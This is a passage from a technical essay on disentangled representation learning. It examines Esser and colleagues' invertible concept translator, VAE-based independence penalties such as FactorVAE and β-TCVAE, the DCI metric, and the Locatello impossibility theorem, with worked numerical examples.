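The paper omits the halves here too. Because the determinants keep their full weight, training with the printed loss would give factors with a variance of one half, and samples from a standard normal would be too spread out by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The code includes the halves and sets $\rho = 0.975$, while the paper reports 0.9. A value below 1 allows for poorly matched pairs, and at exactly 1 the third term would divide by zero.

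Labelled pairs are not always available, so Esser and colleagues also let a user define a concept with two sketches. For roundness, one sketch has mostly round curves and the other mostly angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm redraws each training image in both styles, which gives pairs that differ in roundness. They then reverse the pair model, so that every factor except roundness is correlated.

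### How large each factor should be

Because $T$ preserves the number of dimensions, someone must divide the $N$ entries among the factors before training. Esser and colleagues reason that if a layer records a concept, two images that share it will have correlated hidden vectors. For each concept they add up the correlations over all entries of $v$ to get a score $s_k$, give the residual the maximum score, and set

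$$N_k = \left\lfloor N\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \right\rfloor.$$

This cannot work as printed, because a sum of $N$ correlations can be as large as $N$. In a layer with 64 entries, the residual would score 64. A concept with half that score would receive a share about $e^{32}$ times smaller, which rounds down to no entries. The released code instead divides the total covariance between paired vectors by the total variance, so no score exceeds about 1. It gives the residual a score of 1.

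The test data were ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours. For an autoencoder with 64 hidden entries, the paper reports factor sizes of 12 for the digit and 19 for colour. For a digit classifier of the same size, it reports 22 and 11. This makes sense, because an autoencoder must reproduce colour and a digit classifier doesn't need it. The documentation that Esser and colleagues published with the code gives the same sizes for the classifier, but 13 and 17 for the autoencoder.

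These sizes are weaker evidence about the layer than they seem, because when scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest factor can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the size of the smallest. A digit score of about 0.67 and a colour score of about 0 reproduce the classifier's sizes, so colour receives 11 entries even though the hidden vectors barely reflect it. Because $T$ loses no information, those 11 entries must hold something else. For the CelebA face dataset, the released settings skip the estimate and divide the 64 entries into five nearly equal blocks.

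### The experiments of 2020

Esser and colleagues also swapped factors on two datasets besides the animal faces described earlier. On DeepFashion, which shows people in varied poses, they combined the appearance factor of one photograph with the residual factor of another, and the decoded image showed the first person's clothing in the second person's pose. This is harder than swapping factors between the animal faces, which are roughly aligned. On ColorMNIST, they swapped the digit, colour and residual factors separately. All these results are example pictures with no error rate, so they show that clean swaps occur but not how often.

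To measure image quality, $T$ was trained without any concept labels. Images were then generated by drawing every factor from its normal density, translating the draw back into a representation, and decoding it. The usual score is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a recognition network's features for generated and real images. Lower is better. The comparison included TwoStageVAE, which stacks two autoencoders, and four adversarial generators, which are trained against a network that separates real images from generated ones.

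| Collection | TwoStageVAE | Best adversarial generator | Esser and colleagues | With later code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 29.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9 | 55.2 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| CelebA | 44.4 | 30.3 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Drawing all the factors separately is the use that requires independence, and these scores are good evidence that $T$ came close enough to a factorized density for that purpose. The scores don't measure whether a factor stands for a concept, and they also depend on the autoencoder. Esser and colleagues credit the later improvement to a change in the discriminator, which helps train the autoencoder but not $T$.

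In the last experiment, Esser and colleagues tested which concepts a classifier uses. They took a ColorMNIST classifier with about 97 per cent accuracy and translated its final hidden layer into factors. They varied one factor at a time along a random walk, with a restoring pull to keep it from drifting far, then translated each step back and recorded the predicted class. Varying the digit factor made the representation jump between the clusters of different digits, whereas varying the colour factor mostly left it in its original cluster and hardly changed the class probabilities. They conclude that the classifier is almost invariant to colour.

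The conclusion is plausible, but the test would give much the same result if the colour factor contained no colour, which may well be the case given how little colour the layer seems to record. The walk shows only that the classifier makes little use of those 11 coordinates. In the same test on ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier trained here on animal faces, predictions changed often with roundness and hardly at all with greyscale value. Roundness came from style transfer, which can alter texture as well as outline, so the classifier may be responding to either.

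### How beard and gender leak into each other

In the failed beard edits described earlier, $T$ had no labels, and the direction came from averages over bearded and beardless faces. The beard table, in which men make up 96 per cent of the bearded portraits and 35 per cent of the beardless ones, gives an idea of how much gender such a direction contains. Along any coordinate that records only sex, the two averages therefore differ by 61 per cent of the distance from the average woman to the average man.

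Labelled pairs carry the same correlation, even though they give beard a factor of its own. For CelebA, the released code uses the labels for eyeglasses, male, no beard and smiling. For each image, it picks one of the four labels at random and draws a partner from all the images with the same value of that label, without balancing the other three.

In the beard table, two bearded portraits chosen this way are both men with probability $0.96^2$ and both women with probability $0.04^2$, so they share a sex 92 per cent of the time. Two beardless portraits do so 55 per cent of the time. Over all pairs that define the beard concept, the correlation between the two portraits' sexes is 0.28, the square of the 0.53 correlation between beard and sex, but the pair model sets it to zero.

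This problem could not have shown up in experiments on ColorMNIST, because its colours are random and two images of the same digit are no more likely to share a colour than any other two images.

The effect on training is indirect, because no term of the loss measures an unwanted correlation. An entry of an unshared factor with unit variance costs $\tfrac12$ on average in the second image, however closely it agrees with the first. The choice that matters is which entries go into the shared factor. There, an entry with unit variance and correlation $r$ across pairs costs on average

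$$\frac{1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho r}{2(1 - \rho^2)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ this comes to 4.8 for $r = 0$, 3.4 for $r = 0.28$ and 0.5 for $r = 0.9$. The loss is therefore lowest when the beard factor contains whatever agrees most across beard pairs. In the released CelebA settings that factor has 13 entries, and a yes-or-no property may not vary enough to fill them. Filling the remaining entries with traces of sex gives a lower loss than filling them with something unrelated, such as the background. The sex factor competes for the same information, so the loss does not determine how much of it ends up in the beard factor, but it does not prevent the mixing either.

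Another obstacle is that the sex and beard factors cannot be independent if they match their concepts, because the concepts themselves are dependent. In a supplement, Esser and colleagues reduce each of two factors to a single number and plot one against the other. For digit and colour, the points fill the plot, as they should if the factors are independent. For CelebA, where the points are coloured by gender, one quadrant lacks points, which Esser and colleagues attribute to the shortage of bearded women in the training images. Reducing a factor to one number can distort distances, but the missing points suggest that these factors were not independent, despite the normal density in the training loss.

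### Recovering what the layer has discarded

$T$ can rearrange only the information that the hidden layer has kept. If a classifier has discarded colour, $T$ cannot recover it, and the hidden vector alone does not determine an image. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, get the missing information from a separate autoencoder, whose code $w$ retains nearly the whole image. They train a second invertible network, which receives the classifier's hidden vector $v$ as an extra input, to turn $w$ into a standard normal vector $u$ that represents what $v$ lacks. Keeping $v$ and drawing a new $u$ gives another code, and so another image that the layer should represent in the same way. The earlier paper's method then translates $w$ into named factors.

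They argue that $u$ and $v$ must be independent because they are complementary. This doesn't follow, for a reason similar to why independent modification doesn't imply a factorized density. A layer might record beards and discard sex, and the discarded part would then be correlated with the part it kept. A flexible network can still make $u$ normal for every $v$, but the meaning of $u$ then varies with $v$. The same $u$ could decode to a man for one hidden vector and to a woman for another, much as the same facial-hair rank within each sex corresponds to different amounts of facial hair for men and women.

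This dependence does less harm when the aim is to find out what a layer has kept, and the results are more informative than those of the random walk. Rombach and colleagues trained the small classifier SqueezeNet to recognise digits with random foreground and background colours, and examined it at 20 points during training. After 4,000 steps, the hidden vector explained 38 per cent of the variance in the background-colour factor and under 3 per cent in the digit factor. After 36,000 steps, it explained under 3 per cent in the background-colour factor and 36 per cent in the digit factor. The factors come from the autoencoder, which has to retain colour, so the low final figure for colour is not simply due to a factor that contains no colour information.

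They also studied FaceNet, a face-recognition network. When they generated different images with the same hidden vector, glasses remained visible at every layer, even though glasses don't change who a person is. They then edited six properties of CelebA faces and measured how far each edit moved FaceNet's output. The gender and glasses edits moved it most. But the gender edit also changed hair length in all the examples they show, so part of the distance attributed to gender may come from hair length.

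The beard edit failed in the opposite way from the one in the earlier paper. With labelled pairs, changing the beard factor had no visible effect on women's faces. Rombach and colleagues take this as a sign that their model has learned "the correct causal structure", in which gender causes beards and not the reverse. They say that StarGAN, a specialised face editor that makes local changes, often produces unnatural faces. Their own edits score better than StarGAN's on image quality.

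Their explanation is possible, but a network trained on almost no images of bearded women could behave the same way without learning anything about causes. The beard factor could also work like the rank among portraits of the same sex discussed earlier, which has almost no effect on women. Either way, the edit cannot give a woman a beard, so it fails the earlier paper's test that modifying a factor should alter its concept.

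### Later methods that translate, edit and translate back

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) states the editing rule almost exactly as in 2020. A function $h$ maps the activations to concepts, $f_c$ changes the concepts, and $h^{-1}$ maps them back, so the edit is $h^{-1} \circ f_c \circ h$. The paper notes that researchers usually take $h$ to be injective, meaning that no two activation vectors have the same concept vector. The rule requires an inverse but doesn't require any particular density.

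An injective map can represent more concepts than the layer has dimensions. The common choice is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer vector with few non-zero entries and learns to reconstruct the activations from it. When the concept space has more dimensions than the layer, however, most concept vectors do not correspond to any activation vector, and an edit can easily produce one of these. The inverse is then undefined, so the user has to rely on whatever the trained decoder returns. $T$ avoids this problem because each vector of factors corresponds to exactly one hidden vector.

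*Concept-SAE* (Ding et al., 2025) combines a sparse autoencoder with named concepts. One network identifies from a vision model's features whether and where each concept occurs, and another rebuilds the features from this information. A further autoencoder captures what the named concepts miss, as the residual factor does in the 2020 method. Ding et al. call the concept representation "fully invertible", but the inverse is a learned reconstruction, so its accuracy depends on training.

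*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) edits a large vision model's representation of an image and turns it into a picture with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. To preserve the original picture, the method first runs the diffusion model backwards to find the noise that would reproduce it. That noise carries pose, layout and texture, like the vector $u$ of Rombach and colleagues, while the edited representation determines what changes. The paper calls this division "empirical, not an orthogonality guarantee". One of the method's two ways of finding the noise also loses fine detail, so even an unedited image comes back slightly smoothed.

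*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) starts from a map of the concepts in a representation and their interactions. The user specifies a change to this map, such as erasing a concept or separating two entangled ones, and an optimization procedure adjusts the representation to match. Disentanglement is one of the edits a user can request, whereas in the 2020 method $T$ must disentangle the representation before any editing can begin.

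## Training for independence, and what it leaves undetermined

The translator of Esser and colleagues learns a named concept only if someone supplies pairs or sketches for it. Other researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by training a representation on unlabelled images and penalising statistical dependence between its coordinates, hoping that the independent coordinates will be the concepts. Most of these methods modify the variational autoencoder.

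### The variational autoencoder

Like any autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image. But its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw $z$ from the normal density with those means and variances, $q(z \mid x)$. If $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the image, training maximises the average over all images of

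$$E_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from a noisy code. The divergence compares the encoder's density with a fixed density $p(z)$, called the prior, which is usually a standard normal with independent coordinates. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model.

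With this prior, the divergence in nats is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image is pure noise and has no KL penalty, while one with mean 1 and variance 0.1 has a penalty of 1.2 nats. Training therefore makes a coordinate precise only where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. As Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) describe in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, some coordinates usually become very precise, and the others hold noise that the decoder ignores.

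This penalty looks at one image at a time, so it is not obvious what it has to do with independence. The connection appears when we average it over the collection. Let $q(z)$ be the density of the codes of all images pooled together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, rewrite the ratio inside the divergence as a product of three ratios,

$$\frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z)} = \frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)} \cdot \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} \cdot \prod_j \frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)},$$

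which is possible because the prior is itself a product. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$E_x\, D\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x; z) + TC(z) + \sum_j D\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The ordinary VAE already penalises the information that the code carries about the input, the total correlation of the pooled codes, and the mismatch between each coordinate's marginal density and the normal. For a collection of $N$ images, the information cannot exceed $\log N$. *Hierarchical Disentangled Representations* (Esmaeili, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2018) reports that it often reaches this maximum despite the penalty.

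### Which part each method penalises

The best-known variants differ in how heavily they weight these three parts:

| Method | Information about the input | Total correlation | Mismatch per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| FactorVAE | 1 | $1 + \gamma$ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | $\beta$ | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on covariances | 1, plus a penalty on variances |

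β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2016, multiplies the whole divergence by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. This strengthens the pressure towards independence, but it also makes the encoder discard information about the image. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that disentangling may not require that loss at all. Their FactorVAE leaves the ordinary objective in place and subtracts an extra $\gamma\,TC(z)$. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has the same objective, with $\beta = 1 + \gamma$, and differs only in how it estimates the total correlation.

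DIP-VAE avoids estimating total correlation by pushing the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix. DIP-VAE-I does this for the means $\mu(x)$, and DIP-VAE-II does it for the noisy draws. The covariance penalty is easy to compute but detects only linear dependence, so it would not detect the dependence among the three coins from earlier, which have no covariance.

### Estimating total correlation by shuffling

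The pooled density $q(z)$ is a mixture with one component for every image, so evaluating it exactly for a single code takes a pass through the whole collection. Kim and Mnih avoid computing densities. Each training step does the following:

1. Encode a batch of images, 64 in their experiments, and draw a code for each. These are samples from $q(z)$.
2. Encode another batch and shuffle each coordinate separately across it, so that one image's first coordinate ends up with another image's second. The shuffled codes are approximate samples from $\prod_j q(z_j)$.
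3. Train a classifier to output the probability $C(z)$ that a code is real and not shuffled.
4. Average $\log \frac{C(z)}{1 - C(z)}$ over the real codes. This estimates the total correlation, and the encoder adjusts to reduce it.

The estimate works because the best possible classifier outputs $C(z) = q(z) / \big(q(z) + \prod_j q(z_j)\big)$, which makes $C/(1-C)$ the ratio of the two densities. The linked coins match in nine tosses out of ten. Two heads have probability 0.45 among real pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, so the best classifier outputs $0.45/0.70 = 0.64$. For heads and tails it outputs $0.05/0.30 = 0.17$. The average log-ratio over real pairs is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 = 0.37$ nats, or 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information calculated earlier.

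Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, and Kim and Mnih's consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger $\gamma$, so the estimate was good enough to train with. Chen and colleagues instead estimate $q(z)$ from the encoder's densities for the other images in the batch, with a correction for batch size. Their estimate is also biased, but it needs no second network.

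A large number of coordinates is a further difficulty. In *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, Yeats, Liu and Li (2023) trained a classifier to tell samples of a normal density from uniform noise, and recovered the normal density from its output. This worked up to about 8 dimensions. In higher dimensions, hardly any uniform samples land near the normal ones, so the classifier cannot compare the two densities. FactorVAE's classifier has an easier task, because the shuffled codes it must tell from real ones lie in much the same region. But when Yeats and colleagues trained FactorVAE with 20 coordinates, it did worse than with 10 on all four disentanglement scores, though a stronger penalty recovered most of the loss. Their own method scored about the same with 10 and 20 coordinates, but it has to train a separate classifier for each coordinate, which estimates that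 coordinate's density given all the others.

Researchers are still refining this penalty. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) uses the shuffled-code classifier in an adversarial generator. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) starts from β-TCVAE and splits the total correlation repeatedly into dependence within groups of coordinates and dependence between groups. With four coordinates, for instance,

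$$TC(z) = I(z_1; z_2) + I(z_3; z_4) + I(z_1 z_2;\, z_3 z_4).$$

Splitting the total dependence more finely shows where it lies, but every part is zero when the total is zero, so the split cannot distinguish one set of independent coordinates from another.

### What independence costs in reconstruction

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites, a set of 737,280 small pictures of a white shape that varies in type, size, orientation and position. To score a model, they held one concept fixed while the others varied, and checked whether the coordinate that varied least identified the fixed concept. At the same reconstruction error of about 45, the best average score was 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. On a set of three-dimensional scenes, the best scores were similar, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower error (3,515 against 3,570). So penalizing total correlation worsens reconstruction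 less for a given score than penalizing the whole divergence. Neither method reliably separated shape type on dSprites.

When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on the information term from β-TCVAE, the results barely changed, which supports their view that total correlation is the part that matters for disentangling. However, total correlation is also zero if the encoder ignores the image and outputs the prior every time. Kim and Mnih therefore call a low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", and judge it only alongside reconstruction error. They say "necessary" because they assume the concepts themselves are independent.

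A heavy penalty can also remove concepts. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin, 2019) gives an example with three known components, where training started from the correct answer. With $\beta = 5$, the model dropped one component and rotated the other two until they were perpendicular. The result would count as disentangled, but it describes the data incorrectly.

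### Measuring disentanglement with the DCI score

A model can also score perfectly on a disentanglement metric without representing every concept. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that used three coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size, ignored orientation, and still scored 100 per cent on the original β-VAE metric. The metric uses a classifier to identify which concept was held fixed, and the classifier could infer that it was orientation when all three coordinates varied.

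Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed the DCI score in 2018 to report disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. For each concept, one trains a model to predict it from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate is to the prediction. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate $i$ for concept $j$, with $d$ coordinates and $K$ concepts.

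*Disentanglement* asks whether a coordinate serves a single concept. Divide the importances of coordinate $i$ by their sum to get shares $P_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

$D_i$ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each $D_i$ by the coordinate's share of total importance. *Completeness* measures how far each concept depends on a single coordinate. It uses the same formula with the roles of coordinates and concepts exchanged, so the shares for each concept are taken over the coordinates and the logarithms are to base $d$. The results are then averaged over concepts. *Informativeness* is the prediction error.

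If there are two concepts, digit and colour, a coordinate with importance 0.9 for digit and 0.1 for colour has a disentanglement of 0.53. If only two of a code's ten coordinates encode colour, and they do so equally and encode nothing else, both have a disentanglement of 1, but the completeness for colour is $1 - \log_{10} 2 = 0.70$. Papers often report only the disentanglement part and call it the DCI score.

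The distinction matters when papers compare methods. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose pictures look about equally well separated. The first scores 0.66 and the second 0.33 on Chen and colleagues' mutual information gap, which is higher when each concept is concentrated in one coordinate. On DCI disentanglement, the order reverses, with 0.77 for the first and 0.94 for the second. Both scores require labels for the concepts. The DCI formula has no term for statistical dependence between coordinates, so it can be used to test whether independence helps.

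### Two coordinates and a rotation

Suppose two concepts, $a$ and $b$, are independent standard normals, for example the size and the brightness of an object. A perfect representation would copy them. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{b - a}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normals. The total correlation is zero before and after the rotation, and no penalty in the table above changes.

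But the edits do change, because neither coordinate now changes one concept alone. Solving for the concepts gives $a = (u - v)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (u + v)/\sqrt2$. Raising $u$ by 1 therefore raises both size and brightness by about 0.71, while raising $v$ by 1 raises brightness by that amount and lowers size by the same amount. With importances measured by a linear predictor, the DCI disentanglement falls from 1 to 0, although the code has lost no information.

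An autoencoder can produce the same image from a rotated code, because the decoder can reverse the rotation before generating the image. Rolínek and colleagues prove that neither the likelihood nor its lower bound changes when the encoder rotates its density and the decoder undoes the rotation, provided that the prior is rotationally symmetric, as the standard normal is. They conclude that such objectives "cannot claim to be designed to produce disentangled representations".

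The normal density is a special case. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the examples fill a square. After the rotation they fill a diamond. When $u$ has its largest value, $\sqrt2$, both $a$ and $b$ must be 1 and $v$ must be 0, so $u$ and $v$ are dependent and a test of independence would reject the rotation. A rotation that mixes independent sources can leave them independent only if the sources it mixes are all normal. This is why Comon's independent component analysis can recover sources from a linear mixture when at most one of them is normal.

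Stühmer and colleagues therefore replace the VAE's normal prior with densities that are not symmetric under rotation. In their own example, the choice of density determines whether the coordinates separate horizontal from vertical position. The positions in dSprites fill a square. A flat-topped prior fits the square best when the coordinates run along its sides, so each coordinate captures one direction. A sharply peaked prior, such as the Laplace density, fits best when they run along the diagonals, so each coordinate mixes the two directions. Sparse autoencoders, a common choice for extracting concepts in 2026, suit concepts that are usually absent. They also favour peaked densities, because penalizing the absolute size of activations amounts to assuming a Laplace prior.

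### Nonlinear maps and the impossibility theorem

Non-normal sources solve the problem only for linear mixtures. For nonlinear ones, a construction that goes back to Georges Darmois can turn almost any data into independent coordinates. Given two continuous measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $y_1$ be the rank of $x_1$ among all examples, scaled from 0 to 1, and let $y_2$ be the rank of $x_2$ among examples with the same $x_1$, scaled the same way. In each group, $y_2$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $y_1$, and the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ still determines $(x_1, x_2)$. If $x_1$ is the sum of size and brightness, $y_1$ is the rank of that sum and represents neither one alone. Starting from $x_2$ instead gives another pair of independent coordinates. The earlier beard factor was built this way, by ranking each portrait among others of the same sex.

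Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen used this construction in 1999 to show that independence alone cannot recover sources from a nonlinear mixture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned the argument into a theorem about disentanglement. Let $z$ have at least two coordinates and a factorized density, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many reversible maps $f$ from the support of $z$ to itself such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and, almost everywhere,

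$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

In other words, a change in any one coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

In the proof, $f$ first replaces each coordinate by its rank, then replaces each rank by the value with that rank in a standard normal distribution. It rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the first two steps. For example, suppose two independent coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one data point has the values 0.5 and 0.9. The corresponding normal values are 0 and 1.28. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If only the second coordinate drops from 0.9 to 0.5, both outputs drop from 0.82 to 0.5. Yet over the whole collection, the outputs are still independent and evenly spread.

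If a decoder produces images from $z$, a second decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ produces the same images from $f(z)$. A method trained only on the images cannot determine which description is right, so if it disentangles one set of coordinates, it must entangle the other. More images do not help, because the probability of each possible image is the same under both descriptions.

Stühmer and colleagues correctly reply that the proof covers only priors that factorize over every coordinate, whereas theirs allows dependence within groups. But dependent priors have the same ambiguity. Darmois's construction turns any continuous density into independent coordinates. Rotating these coordinates and then inverting the construction gives a map that preserves the prior but mixes its original coordinates. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent priors.

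The theorem rules out learning concepts from images alone when the decoder can be arbitrary. A method could still succeed if something such as the architecture, the training noise or a regularity in real images favours the right decoder over its equivalents. Locatello and colleagues call these preferences inductive biases and argue that papers should state which ones they rely on.

### What 12,000 trained models showed

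To see whether existing methods had useful biases anyway, Locatello and colleagues tested six of them. These were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE, all discussed above, and a method that gradually relaxes the limit on information. They trained each method on seven image datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same architecture and ten coordinates. The longer 2020 version of the paper added an eighth dataset, which brought the total to over 14,000 models.

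The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. No method was consistently best, and in many cases a run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

This is a problem because nobody in the study could recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error, the lower bound and the estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Copying good settings from a labelled dataset to another dataset helped little. Settings chosen with one score did at least as well as a random choice 81 per cent of the time on the same dataset, but only 59 per cent on a different one, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

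Chen and colleagues reported a strong relation between low total correlation and disentanglement, but they averaged over many runs for each value of $\beta$. An average can improve with the penalty even when individual runs with the same total correlation differ widely, so the findings are compatible. Yeats and colleagues also found that, in their own method, lower estimated dependence went with a higher mutual information gap (a correlation of magnitude 0.82). That analysis pooled two collections and included runs with no penalty, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

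The study also tested whether the penalties achieve independence. For the noisy codes used in training, total correlation generally fell as the penalty grew. But people who use a VAE's representation normally take the mean $\mu(x)$, without the noise, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

Added noise can explain the difference. Suppose two means each have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to both. The noisy codes then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.16, so their total correlation is 0.01 nats, compared with 0.51 nats for the means. The noise lowers the penalty without making the means less dependent. Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a normal density, which captures only linear dependence.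 Their high values for the means are therefore reliable evidence of dependence, but the noisy codes could still be dependent despite their low values. The network of Esser and colleagues adds no noise when it translates a vector, so its penalty applies to the same factors that the user edits.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the popular claim that disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with better learning from small samples, but they advise caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled. Most of the datasets were also synthetic, with concepts that varied independently, so these methods should do better on them than on everyday photographs.

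### What removes the ambiguity

#### The decoder's own bias

Many VAEs learn recognisable concepts, even though their objective seems unaffected by rotating the latent space. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which can only add independent noise to each coordinate and so breaks the rotational symmetry.

In a small linear decoder, for example, moving one unit along $a$ might change the image by 3 and moving one unit along $b$ might change it by 1, with the two changes perpendicular. Noise with variances $\sigma_1^2$ on $a$ and $\sigma_2^2$ on $b$ then causes an average squared error of $9\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. The divergence penalizes precision through $-\log \sigma_1^2 - \log \sigma_2^2$, and this penalty stays fixed if $\sigma_1^2 \sigma_2^2$ is held at 0.0001. Under that constraint, the error is smallest, at 0.06, when the more sensitive coordinate gets less noise,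 with $\sigma_1^2 = 0.0033$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0.03$.

After a rotation by 45 degrees, each coordinate changes the image by the same amount, $\sqrt{(9 + 1)/2} = 2.24$, so both get a variance of 0.01 and the error rises to 0.10. Training therefore favours the original axes. Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this result for nonlinear decoders, in which the noise favours decoders whose coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions, much as principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

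This bias recovers concepts only if they happen to affect the pixels in that way. If $a$ and $b$ both changed the image by 3, every rotation would have the same error and nothing would determine the axes. If two concepts changed overlapping pixels in similar ways, the bias would favour perpendicular mixtures of them, as it did in the example by Stühmer and colleagues.

#### Auxiliary variables

Another remedy is to record the circumstances of each example, such as its time or class, and require independence within each circumstance. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are normal with variance 1 in the morning, and that in the evening the variance of $a$ is 4. The rotated coordinates $u$ and $v$ are independent in the morning but have a correlation of −0.6 in the evening, so only the original axes are independent at both times.

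With enough variation of this kind, and further assumptions, the concepts become *identifiable* even after nonlinear mixing, meaning that the data and assumptions together determine them up to reordering and rescaling. Locatello and colleagues single out a 2016 result of this type by Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka, which uses changes over time, as a promising way around their theorem. The requirement is also weaker than a factorized density. If $a$ and $b$ are independent at any given hour but both have higher variance in the evening, their extreme values tend to occur together, so they are dependent over the whole day.

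#### Pairs of examples

Esser and colleagues train on pairs that share a concept, and their loss penalises the rotation that a penalty on total correlation misses. Suppose the digit and colour factors have one coordinate each, and the digit coordinate has a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ across pairs that share a digit. A coordinate that mixes digit and colour equally has a correlation of only 0.45 across such pairs. By the formula given earlier for a shared entry, its average loss rises from 0.5 to 2.6 nats.

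Training does not determine the rotation within a factor. In the autoencoder for coloured digits, the digit factor has 12 entries. If we apply one rotation to those entries in both images of every pair, all lengths, distances and determinants stay the same, so the loss does too. A user can therefore swap the whole digit factor but has no reason to expect any single entry to represent anything. Separating the parts of a concept, such as the length and colour of hair, would require separate pairs for each part.

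Training constrains the residual factor even less. Suppose that the network rotates the residual by an angle that depends on the digit factor. The loss stays the same, because the residual is still standard normal and independent of the digit, the determinant is unchanged, and no pair chosen by digit or colour shares a residual. But if a user swaps the digit and keeps the residual, the residual's 33 numbers decode differently with the new digit, and the thickness or slant of the stroke may change as well. When Esser and colleagues swapped the class of animals, the direction of gaze stayed the same, which suggests that training did not end in such a solution there. The network's own biases must have prevented it, because neither the pairs nor the factorized density rules it out.

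Later methods that target named concepts, such as Concept-SAE from 2025, often rely on labels in a similar way. Labels determine which coordinates represent which concept without requiring the coordinates to be independent.

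## What happens when concepts are correlated in the data

When concepts are independent, a factorized density leaves open which coordinates represent them. When concepts are correlated, it rules out the correct coordinates altogether. Suppose that each factor matches one concept, $z_k = h_k(c_k)$, where every $h_k$ is reversible. Relabelling the values of each concept separately can neither create nor remove dependence between them, so

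$$TC(z) = TC(c).$$

If the concepts are dependent, the right-hand side is greater than zero. Factors that match the concepts one to one are then also dependent, so factors with a factorized density must mix concepts, even with a better network or more data.

### Height and foot length

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses height and foot length as an example. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can easily imagine one changing without the other. Let $c_1$ be height and $c_2$ foot length, both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The faithful code $z = c$ then has a total correlation of $-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.51$ nats.

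An independent code is easy to construct:

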